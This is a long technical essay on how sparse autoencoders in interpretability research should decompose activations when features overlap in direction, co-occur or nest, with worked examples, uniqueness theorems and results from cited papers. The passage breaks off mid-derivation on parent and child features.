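# What a sparse autoencoder should output when features are not orthogonal

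## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and how can features overlap?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by breaking down their internal computations. Researchers turned to it because networks are hard to explain one neuron at a time. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

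Nameable properties are seldom independent. December goes with Christmas, and every mention of Detroit is also a mention of an American city. A layer with a thousand dimensions may also hold ten thousand properties, which is too many for the network to store all of them at right angles. Several different lists of properties can then rebuild the same activity about equally well, and researchers disagree about which one an autoencoder should find. The right list would be fairly clear if the properties were independent and stored at right angles.

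### Activations and feature directions

For every position in the input (in a language model, every word or piece of a word), each layer of a network holds a vector of numbers, the activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents there, for instance that the text is in French. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a fixed direction in the space of activations, and the activation is approximately a weighted sum of those directions:

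$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $m$ entries, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is the strength of that feature on this input, which is zero when the feature is absent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that the strengths are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from strengths to activation is linear. The paper also concedes that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and it does not settle on a definition of "feature". The definition it leans towards is a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

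A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, which is called superposition, some pair of feature directions must have a non-zero cosine. This causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also includes a contribution from every active feature that overlaps it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Put three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −1/2. If one feature is active with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values of $t$, 0 and 0. If two features are active with strength $t$, each reads as $t/2$. If all three are active with strength $t$, the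 directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input.

The overlap forced by crowding can be slight, though. For $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs is at least $d(d-m)/m$. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that minimum is 90,000 over about 100 million pairs, or a typical cosine of 0.03. If two related features in such a layer have a cosine of 0.5, the number of features does not explain it, so one has to look at how the two features behave in the data.

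### The autoencoder

The autoencoder has to run the sum backwards without knowing either the directions or the strengths. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c$$

The list $z$ is the code for this activation, and each entry $z_i$ is the value of one latent, a hidden unit of the autoencoder. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Row $i$ of $E$ is the latent's encoder direction, which together with the bias $b_i$ determines when the latent fires. Column $i$ of $D$ is its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to $z_i$. The columns of $D$ make up the dictionary. In most designs a latent's two directions can differ, so the latent can fire on one pattern and add a different one to the reconstruction, but tied autoencoders require the two directions to be the same.

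Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of this sort on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Their training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

averaged over the activations. The squared error rewards a faithful reconstruction, and the L1 penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher picks, rewards a sparse code. The decoder directions have length one, since otherwise training could dodge the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. Neither term refers to features, or to what the larger network does with the activation afterwards.

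Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose such a simple encoder because they worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the larger network cannot access. Finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard, and the network is certainly not solving that problem.

The L1 penalty is one of several ways to make the code sparse, and it penalises latents in proportion to their values. TopK instead keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each input and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, below which the latent outputs zero and above which it passes its value on unchanged; training then penalises L0, the number of active latents. If a latent already points exactly along a feature of strength $a$, and nothing else is active, L1 training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent's value is too small even though its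 direction is correct. Later designs, as Shi and colleagues explain, loosen this link between whether a latent fires and how large its value is.

Bricken and colleagues call the latents themselves "features". Shi and colleagues keep the terms separate, because whether a latent matches a feature of the network is an open question. The number of latents in a dictionary does not settle it. They report that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, are live. They also report that the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders, came with the caution that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

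### Direction, co-occurrence and nesting

Calling two features "not orthogonal" can describe either the network or the data. In the network, two features overlap when their directions $w_i$ and $w_j$ have a non-zero cosine. In the data, two features co-occur when they are active on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Nesting is a stricter relationship in the data. *A is for Absorption* (2024) defines a child feature as one that is never active without its parent, as with "Detroit" and "American city".

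The months of the year are an example of features whose directions don't match how often they occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took the 10,000 most frequent words in a corpus, leaving out words like "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of text as a list of ones and zeros. They then trained small networks to compress this list into a narrower layer and reconstruct it. These networks stand in for the model under study and are not sparse autoencoders. Since each word is a feature, the researchers could read every feature's direction directly from the weights.

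In the text, January appears with February and December more often than with August. In a network with a layer of 1,000 dimensions, the twelve month directions form a circle in calendar order, and none of them is orthogonal to the others. As the layer gets wider, their directions get closer to orthogonal, even though the text and the co-occurrence in it stay the same. The first ten Roman numerals still overlap at a width where the months have become orthogonal.

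Overlap between features that occur together can help reconstruction. In the same experiments, the word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get dimensions of their own. When one of them is the only word in the input, the reconstruction loses almost all of it. In real passages, the neighbouring words contribute to the right part of the output, and the reconstruction captures more than half of the variance. This fits the results of Elhage and colleagues, whose toy networks made correlated features orthogonal if there was room and placed them close together if there was not. When there was too little room even for that, the network kept only a single direction for their sum.

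Features that exclude one another went the other way in those toy networks, which tended to make them overlap, preferably with a negative cosine. That makes sense, since interference between features that never meet does no damage. Bricken and colleagues explain a neuron that responds to many non-English languages along these lines: languages are close to mutually exclusive, so a network can afford to let them share. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, put the point into a formula. For two latents $i$ and $j$ they measure the interaction as

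$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\pi$ is the share of inputs on which both fire, and $M$ is the average product of their values when they do. Suppose $M$ is 1. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 that fires together on one input in 10,000 scores 0.00005. A pair with a cosine of only 0.05 that fires together on one input in ten scores 0.005, a hundred times as much. If $\pi$ is zero, the overlap is what they call unrealized, however large the cosine.

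Overlap without co-occurrence sometimes suggests that we have picked the wrong features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on the relative positions of the 1,000 most populous American cities (for example, Seattle is north-west of Denver), and showed it each pair only once, so no two cities were correlated. The learned vectors still contained a map, and a linear readout fitted on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that carry the coordinates reduced accuracy on the task from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22%. The geometry of the thousand city vectors is puzzling if each city is treated as a feature, but not if the features are the two coordinates. The months are different, because their circular arrangement does follow from which months appear together.

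Nesting, where a child feature is active only when its parent is, also doesn't determine the angle between their directions. Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the child's. On an input where both are active with strength 1, the activation is $p + c$ whether the two are perpendicular or have a cosine of 0.5, because nesting only constrains when the features are active. Nested features can also be weakly correlated. If the parent is active on 10% of inputs and the child on 0.1%, the correlation between them is only about 0.09, so a search for strongly correlated pairs would miss them even though the child's activity always implies the parent's.

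The distinction matters in practice because autoencoders fail differently in the two cases. Nested features can lead to absorption, in which the parent's latent does not fire where a child's latent does. *Feature Hedging* (2025) gives the example of a "Cities in USA" latent that does not fire on New York or Detroit. Features that only tend to occur together can lead to hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

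### What to ask of a dictionary

People judge dictionaries by three criteria that conflict with one another. Reconstruction is how close $\hat{x}$ is to $x$, usually reported as explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Sparsity is a low L0 or L1. Recovery is how well the latents match the network's features in direction, firing pattern or both. Researchers can measure reconstruction and sparsity on any network, but to measure recovery they need to know the true features. They know these when they make the activations themselves by choosing directions and adding them together.

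An autoencoder can do well on reconstruction and sparsity, the two measurable criteria, without recovering the underlying features. In an extreme case that nobody trains, the dictionary has one direction for every activation in the data. It reconstructs everything perfectly with one active latent per input, without identifying any underlying features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, the total information in the autoencoder and the data, sometimes favoured codes with hundreds of active latents. The team instead used a combination of reconstruction error, firing frequencies, toy models and manual inspection of the latents.

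The question of what the autoencoder should output came up in a comment thread under *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum post by Noa Nabeshima. The post describes an autoencoder that must reconstruct the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole dictionary, so that general features get latents first. David Chanin, who co-wrote *A is for Absorption*, had tried a small version on made-up activations with one parent feature and two child features, all mutually orthogonal. He commented that narrow autoencoders do not learn the parent cleanly, because its latent has some of each child mixed in.

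Nabeshima was not sure that this was a mistake. Suppose that, whenever the parent is active, each child is active with probability 0.4, never both at once. The activations then form three clusters, at $p$, $p + c_1$ and $p + c_2$. The features are orthogonal and the clusters are not: $p$ has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others, and those two have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. A reasonable dictionary, Nabeshima suggested, might have one latent for "one of these three clusters is active" and three more for the individual clusters. The general latent would naturally contain a bit of each child, since the average of the clusters is $p + 0.4c_1 + 0.4c_2$. Nabeshima called all this sketchy and doubted that anyone had settled a more basic matter: "How exactly do we want the SAEs to behave in various scenarios?" (SAE is the usual abbreviation for sparse autoencoder.)

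Chanin replied that the goal should be to recover the true underlying features, at least in toy settings where the researcher knows them. He had little faith in results from real language models when an autoencoder could not handle a simple case without superposition.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, accept slightly worse reconstruction in exchange for less absorption, which is already a judgement about what the output should be. Both proposed dictionaries fit the toy data. The reason to favour Chanin's is that the data came from three directions, a fact that the researcher knows but the training loss never uses. Nobody has the equivalent information for a language model. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether such models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are only a convenient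 description after the fact, although similar latents repeatedly appeared in separately trained models.

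## If features overlap only in direction, is there a right answer?

There is usually a right answer when features switch on independently and only their directions overlap. If few features are active at once and the data contain enough different combinations of them, only one dictionary of the right size can reconstruct the activations with so few active latents, apart from changes in the order and scale of its directions. That dictionary is not orthogonal. Even with the right dictionary, a standard sparse autoencoder's encoder often cannot compute the matching code.

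### Two overlapping directions

Suppose two features have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both directions have length one, and their cosine is 0.6. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is $(1, 0)$. Taking the inner product of this activation with each direction gives 1 and 0.6, but the correct strengths are 1 and 0. The 0.6 is interference, and an encoder that outputs it for the second feature has detected a feature that is absent.

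A better encoder direction for each latent gives 1 on the latent's own feature and 0 on the other. For the first latent, call the direction $(a, b)$. The two requirements are $a = 1$ and $0.6a + 0.8b = 0$, so $b = -0.75$. The second latent needs $a = 0$ and $0.8b = 1$. The encoder directions are therefore

$$e_1 = (1, -0.75), \qquad e_2 = (0, 1.25)$$

They recover the coefficients of any mixture of $d_1$ and $d_2$. For example, the activation $2d_1 + 3d_2$ is $(3.8, 2.4)$, and the two readings are $3.8 - 1.8 = 2$ and $3$.

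A latent's encoder and decoder directions should differ when features overlap. The first latent's decoder direction has to be $d_1$, because that is what the feature adds to the activation. Its encoder direction has to tilt away from $d_1$ until it is perpendicular to $d_2$. A tied autoencoder can't do this because it uses the same direction for both. Without a bias, it encodes the activation $(1, 0)$ as $(1, 0.6)$ and reconstructs it as $(1.36, 0.48)$. A threshold of 0.7 would set the second latent to zero here, but not if the first feature had strength 2, because the second latent would then be 1.2.

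Unmixing the features makes the code more sensitive to noise. Both encoder directions have length 1.25, so they amplify noise in the activation by up to that factor. For two feature directions with cosine $c$, this length is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which rises to 3.2 at a cosine of 0.95. Two nearly parallel features are still separable in principle, but a little noise can make it hard to tell which is active.

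A dictionary with the perpendicular directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ also reconstructs every activation perfectly, so we have to compare the two dictionaries by sparsity. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, always with strength 1, the overlapping dictionary uses 0.2 active latents per input on average. The perpendicular one uses 0.29, because its first latent fires whenever either feature is active. Its average L1 is also higher, at 0.24 against 0.2.

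### A third direction in the same plane

If a third direction, $d_3$, points along $d_1 + d_2 = (1.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1.79, then the activation $(1.6, 0.8)$ has two exact descriptions. The first two features could both be active with strength 1, for an L1 of 2, or the third could be active alone with strength 1.79. The second description has fewer active features and a lower L1, but it is wrong if the first two features were active, which we can't determine from the geometry alone.

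Using $d_3$ still gives a lower L1 penalty when the strengths are unequal. The activation $(1.3, 0.4)$ can be written as $d_1 + 0.5d_2$, with an L1 of 1.5, or as $0.5d_1 + 0.89d_3$, with an L1 of 1.39. Both codes have two active latents, so their L0 is the same.

Overlap between $d_1$ and $d_2$ reduces the L1 saved by merging them. If the two were perpendicular, their sum would have length 1.41, and merging them would save 0.59 of L1 instead of 0.21. The ambiguity arises because the plane contains more directions than dimensions, not because $d_1$ and $d_2$ overlap.

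A large sample of activations can sometimes show whether there is a third feature, even when a single activation can't. If there is no third feature, and the strengths of the other two vary independently, the activations with both active spread over the whole wedge between $d_1$ and $d_2$. Hardly any lie exactly along $d_3$, whereas a third feature would add a visible line of activations there. This test fails if each feature only ever has one strength, because there is then a cluster at $(1.6, 0.8)$ with or without a third feature. Only the size of the cluster could help. Two independent features that are each active on 10% of inputs are both active on 1% of them, so a larger cluster would suggest a third feature. But this inference assumes independence, and without that assumption the cluster could be larger because the first two features tend to occur together.

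### If the researcher already knows the dictionary

Signal-processing researchers met the same problem decades before anyone trained autoencoders on language models. In the easier version, the researcher has the true directions and wants the code for a given activation. Let $\mu$, the mutual coherence of the dictionary, be the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. A theorem that *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits to Donoho and colleagues guarantees that a code is the only one so sparse if its number of active features is less than

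$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

*Conditions for Unique Reconstruction of Sparse Signals Using Compressive Sensing Methods* (2017) shows that an activation has at most one code with $K$ active features when $(2K-1)\mu < 1$. Suppose two such codes give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most $2K$ directions that adds up to zero. In the square table of cosines between those directions, every diagonal entry is 1, and the absolute values of the other entries in a row add up to at most $(2K-1)\mu$. Because this is below 1, the directions are linearly independent, so the two codes must be the same.

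For $\mu = 0.15$ the bound is 3.83, so any code with up to three active features is unique, but the guarantee does not cover four. With $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ in one plane, $\mu$ is 0.89 and the bound is 1.06, so the guarantee covers only a single active feature. The activation $(1.6, 0.8)$ showed that this limit is correct.

The guarantee is weak for dictionaries of the size people use. The largest cosine, $\mu$, cannot be smaller than the typical overlap forced by crowding, so for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions it is at least 0.03, and the theorem covers at most 17 active features. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* notes that the theorem never covers more than about half the square root of the number of dimensions. If the directions for just two months have a cosine of 0.5, the guarantee shrinks to one active feature, even if every other pair in the dictionary is nearly perpendicular.

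Codes beyond the bound can still be unique, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. A sharper theorem uses the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. A code is unique if it has fewer than half that many active features. Three directions in a plane have a spark of 3. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a spark of 1,001, so codes with 500 active features are still unique. But the spark is very hard to compute for a large dictionary. Refining the coherence bound takes little computation, but the gain may be slight. In a worked example from *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions* (2012), the bound rises from 1.13 to 1.23, which still guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active feature.

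Uniqueness is also little use if a trace of noise can turn one code into another. The restricted isometry property deals with this. A dictionary $D$ has it at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every code $z$ with at most $k$ active entries. The condition compares the length of the code with the length of the activation it produces. For perpendicular directions the two are equal and $\delta$ is zero, so the property requires any small group of directions to behave almost as if they were perpendicular. The difference between two codes with $k$ active features has up to $2k$ active entries. If the property holds for $2k$ with $\delta$ below 1, two clearly different codes cannot produce nearly identical activations.

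In the two-direction example, the codes $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ both have a squared length of 2, and the activations they produce have squared lengths of 3.2 and 0.8. These are the largest and smallest values possible for codes of that length, so $\delta$ is 0.6. After $d_3$ is added to the dictionary, the code $(1, 1, -1.79)$ produces an activation of zero, so $\delta$ must be at least 1.

Random directions satisfy this property with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant multiple of $K\log(N/K)$, where $N$ is the number of features and $K$ is the number active at once. For 20 active features out of 10,000, $K\log(N/K)$ is about 124. Crowding by itself is therefore fairly harmless. A layer with a few hundred or a thousand dimensions can hold many more features than dimensions, in overlapping directions, and its activations can still determine which features are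 active. Related features are more worrying because their directions may be far from random.

### What a single encoder layer can compute

Even when the right code is unique, a sparse autoencoder may not find it. Sparse coding, the older method, solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. A sparse autoencoder trains one encoder and applies it to all of them, which takes much less computation. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and the amortisation gap is how far the encoder's codes fall short of the optimal ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder as amortised sparse coding in this sense, and notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and well enough trained.

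A simple encoder already fails on the three directions in a plane. Suppose only one feature is active at a time, so the correct code is unique. The third latent should fire on $d_3$ but not on $d_1$ or $d_2$. If it is a ReLU latent without a bias, its encoder direction must have an inner product of zero or less with both $d_1$ and $d_2$. But $d_3$ is a positive multiple of their sum, so the inner product with $d_3$ is also zero or less, and the latent never fires. A bias helps only if feature strengths are fixed, because the activations $2d_1$ and $d_1 + d_2$ have the same inner product with $d_3$. TopK with $k = 1$ solves this case because it compares the latents and keeps the largest.

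O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove more generally that a ReLU encoder cannot recover all the correct codes. They assume more features than dimensions, at least two features active at once, and a dictionary good enough that the correct codes are recoverable. When feature $j$ alone is active with strength 1, the value of latent $j$ before the ReLU must be 1, and every other latent's value must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes it. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active with strength 1, latent $i$'s value is 1 plus feature $j$'s contribution, because the encoder is linear before the ReLU. The total must still be 1, so that contribution must be exactly zero. This applies to every pair, so the latents' values before the ReLU would all have to be independent of one another, which is impossible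 because they are computed from an activation with fewer dimensions than there are features. This is why the three directions at 120 degrees, which give the correct value for one active feature, give only half the true strength when two are equally active.

This theorem concerns the worst case, because it requires exact codes for every possible combination and strength of features. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that a one-layer encoder can find the active features with high probability on typical inputs. To measure the gap in practice, they made activations from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and computed the correlation between true strengths and matched latents. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one. Optimising the code separately for each activation, starting from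 the standard encoder's output, scored higher still.

When the dictionary was unknown, sparse coding beat the standard autoencoder by over 10% on the codes and about 10% on the directions. A weak encoder can apparently harm the dictionary too, presumably because the decoder learns to compensate for the encoder's mistakes. But some of the difference may arise because the feature strengths came from a normal distribution. Half of them were negative, and a ReLU latent cannot output a negative value.

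O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 16,896 latents. The encoder with a hidden layer reconstructed the activations slightly better than the standard one (a normalised error of 0.055 against 0.061) and used fewer active latents. Its latents were also easier to explain. To test this, one copy of GPT-4o wrote a description of each latent, and a second copy used the description to predict where the latent fired. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the standard one.

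The researchers take this as a refutation of the view that interpretability requires simple encoders. But Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder because they worried that a stronger one might find features the network itself cannot access. The result does not address that worry, because a latent can be easy to describe and still be of no use to the network. Interpretability also did not simply follow from better inference. Sparse coding, which had performed best on the artificial data, also scored about 0.6 on GPT-2, and the researchers suspect that they had not trained it well enough.

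### When only one feature is active

The question has a complete answer for a simple case, a tied autoencoder with no bias and no sparsity penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights that minimise its reconstruction error, assuming that features share dimensions in the patterns that Elhage and colleagues had found in toy networks, such as opposite pairs and regular polygons. Under that assumption, an optimal dictionary consists of the true feature directions, but the codes can still be badly wrong.

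In an example from Cui and colleagues, three features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and their directions are 120 degrees apart. The autoencoder outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same vector, and no method could tell the two cases apart from the vector alone. The network lost that information before the autoencoder received the vector. Cui and colleagues present the missing features as a limit of sparse autoencoders, which is only partly fair, because the encoder causes only the rest of the error, from 0.4, 0.2 and 0 down to 0.3, 0 and 0.

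In another of their examples, two features point in exactly opposite directions, with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. Only the difference of 0.2 remains in the activation, and the autoencoder outputs 0.2 and 0, which is the sparsest correct description of that activation. No autoencoder could be expected to recover the true features here. At most, it could find the sparsest code consistent with the activation, which sometimes doesn't match the true features.

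Cui and colleagues prove that both problems disappear as the probability of each feature being active goes to zero. The true directions become the unique optimum and the codes become correct, because nearly every nonzero activation contains only one feature, with no others to interfere. In a test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the average number of features that activated the same latent fell as the features became sparser.

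The proof also assumes that no two features have a positive cosine, and the first example of this section shows why. With a cosine of 0.6 and tied weights, the second latent outputs 0.6 even when only the first feature is active. Extreme sparsity does not help with this, but an untied encoder does. Cui and colleagues conclude that full separation is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. That conclusion is too broad because their setting excludes biases, separate encoder directions and any search for a better code.

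### If the researcher has to learn the dictionary

In a real network, the directions have to be learned from the activations. The classical result for this case is from Hillar and Sommer (2011), *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They assume that each activation is a noiseless combination of at most $k$ of $m$ directions, and that no two codes that sparse give the same activation. They show that, with enough suitably varied samples, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with at most $k$ active latents must be the original one, up to the order and scaling of its directions. This holds for any learning method and requires no other condition on the learned dictionary.

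The reasoning is easiest to see for small $k$. If one feature is active at a time, the activations lie along $m$ separate lines, and a dictionary that uses one latent per activation must contain those lines. If two are active at a time, each pair of features spans a plane. With enough samples in each plane, another dictionary cannot use different pairs of latents for different parts of the same plane, so one of its pairs must span the whole plane. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 in a single line, which gives the direction of feature 1.

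The data can identify a feature's direction only if the feature appears in different combinations with other features. If features 1 and 2 were only ever active together, the data would determine only the plane containing their directions, and any two directions spanning that plane would fit equally well. If their strengths also kept a fixed ratio, the data would determine only a single line, along a weighted sum of the two directions.

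The theorem assumes samples from every possible combination of $k$ features. If the strengths are random, $k+1$ samples of each combination are enough. With 16 features and 3 active, there are 560 combinations, which makes 2,240 samples. With 4,096 features and 40 active, the total is about $10^{98}$ samples, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) later extended the guarantees to noisy data. It shows that some or all of the original directions are recoverable even if the number of distinct combinations in the data grows only polynomially, or if the researcher overestimates the dictionary's size.

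The exact theorem recovers both the dictionary and the codes, but in practice a researcher might recover only one of them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. Their proof builds a dictionary with four directions in one plane. If the outer pair is $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the inner pair is $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$, then the activation $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the outer pair with strengths of 1, and also the sum of the inner pair with strengths of 0.75. Both codes are exact and each uses two latents, so two training runs could learn the same four directions and still use different latents for the same activation.

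The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. The proof also relies on latents that can be negative. With non-negative latents, the inner pair cannot represent $(1, 0)$, so the ambiguity is limited to activations between the two inner directions.

Nelson and colleagues use a relaxed version of the restricted isometry property to rule out this kind of ambiguity. Checking the full property means testing every combination of latents, which is impractical for a dictionary of any size. The relaxed version covers only combinations that occur. For any two activations in the data, the latents active on either one must together behave almost as if they were perpendicular. The four directions in a plane would violate this if both pairs occurred in the data.

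Under this condition, two training runs that both reconstruct very accurately must arrive at nearly the same dictionary and codes, provided the codes are varied enough. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. When the researchers later checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, they found that their original assumption about how varied the codes must be was too weak, and they replaced it with a stronger one.

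The theorem shows what makes codes stable, but we can't use it to guarantee stability for a trained autoencoder. With 40 active latents and activations of length one, the constants in the proof require a reconstruction error below $10^{-30}$. The autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, had mean squared errors between 0.15 and 0.18. If two training runs disagree, at least one has learned the wrong dictionary, but agreement doesn't show that either is right, because both can learn the same wrong one.

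Their experiments include an almost pure test of directional overlap. They drew 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and made activations from them, drawing the strengths independently and keeping only the largest strengths. They trained four types of autoencoder several times each, on these activations and on those of Pythia-160M, and compared the runs in pairs. In the table, "Dictionary" is the average absolute cosine between matched decoder directions, and "Active latents" is the overlap between the sets of latents that fire on the same input, with 1 meaning identical sets.

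| Autoencoder in Nelson and colleagues | Random directions: dictionary | Random directions: active latents | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with signed latents | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| The same, with an isometry penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

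On random directions, the results fit the theory well. Plain TopK does badly partly because it does not allow negative latents, even though the strengths could be negative. Signed latents make the dictionary stable across runs, but the overlap between active sets is only 0.487. The encoder causes this mismatch. Computing codes from the same dictionaries with matching pursuit, which adds directions one at a time, raised the overlap to 0.914. With an encoder that refines its code over five steps, runs agree almost perfectly. When the directions came in clusters instead, agreement was lower, at 0.932 for the dictionary and 0.873 for the active latents.

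These improvements do not carry over to Pythia-160M. The isometry penalty made the dictionary better behaved and the codes computed by matching pursuit more stable, but it made the encoder's own codes less stable. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction of the four and the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this mainly to training difficulties, and add that the autoencoders may have been too small for the data.

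Another possibility is that language does not meet the theorem's assumptions. One of them is that, for every latent, some pair of inputs shares that active latent and no other. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "Detroit" and another for "American city", and both fire whenever their features are present. Then no such pair exists for the Detroit latent, because any two inputs that mention Detroit also share the "American city" latent.

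## If one feature implies another, which latents should fire?

Every labrador is a dog, so when a text mentions a labrador, the features "dog" and "labrador" are both active. An autoencoder can describe this input in at least three ways. The dog and labrador latents can both fire, each adding its own direction. In absorption, the labrador latent fires alone and adds both directions. In splitting, the dictionary has a latent for each breed but no dog latent, and each breed latent includes the dog direction.

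If both latents fire, anyone looking for dogs only has to read the "dog" latent, and the code records the strength of each feature separately. But the code then has a second active latent that adds no information about whether there is a dog, because "labrador" already implies it.

Under absorption, the dog latent adds the correct direction but doesn't fire on labradors. The labrador latent, which fires on the correct inputs, adds the dog direction along with the labrador direction. This still reconstructs the activation in full, but to find all the dogs, we have to know which other latents include the dog direction.

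Splitting avoids hidden exceptions because no latent looks like a general dog latent. The only trace of what the breeds share is the similarity between their decoder directions. But splitting works only if the text names a breed whenever it mentions a dog. "The dog barked" doesn't name one, so some latent has to cover it. If that latent adds the dog direction and fires only when the text names no breed, it is the same dog latent as in the absorption case. Splitting is therefore the special case of absorption in which every mention of a dog names a breed.

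*A is for Absorption* treats some splitting as harmless. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, it finds one latent that fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to name, and a researcher might want either the pair or a single latent for the letter. Absorption is more troublesome because the cases where a latent fails to fire look arbitrary and are easy to miss.

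### The cost of each output

Suppose the dog direction $d$ and the labrador direction $l$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and both features have strength 1 when active. A dog that is not a labrador appears on 25% of inputs, a labrador on another 25%, and no dog on the rest. If both latents fire on labradors, they represent the activation $d + l$ with a value of 1 each. Under absorption, only the labrador latent fires, with decoder direction $(d + l)/\sqrt{2}$ and a value of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly.

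| Output | Values on a labrador | Expected L0 | Expected L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | dog 1, labrador 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Absorption | labrador 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

To include splitting, suppose the other dogs are all poodles, and poodle has a third direction perpendicular to the other two. Every dog input now has two active features, so the dog direction never appears alone. Firing both latents gives an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1. With one latent per breed, the L0 is 0.5 and the L1 is 0.71, and the dog direction shows up only in the cosine of 0.5 between the two breed latents.

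Absorption reduces L1 by less when the feature directions overlap, as does merging two independent features into one latent. At a cosine of 0.6, $d + l$ has length 1.79, so L1 with absorption is $0.25 + 0.25 \times 1.79 = 0.70$. That is a reduction of 0.05, compared with 0.15 when the directions are orthogonal. L0 still falls by 0.25.

### Why the activations allow several answers

Absorption and firing both are two members of a larger family of dictionaries. Let $a_p$ and $a_c$ be the directions of the parent and the child, with strengths $z_p$ and $z_c$. For any number $t$,

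$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + t z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - t a_p)$$

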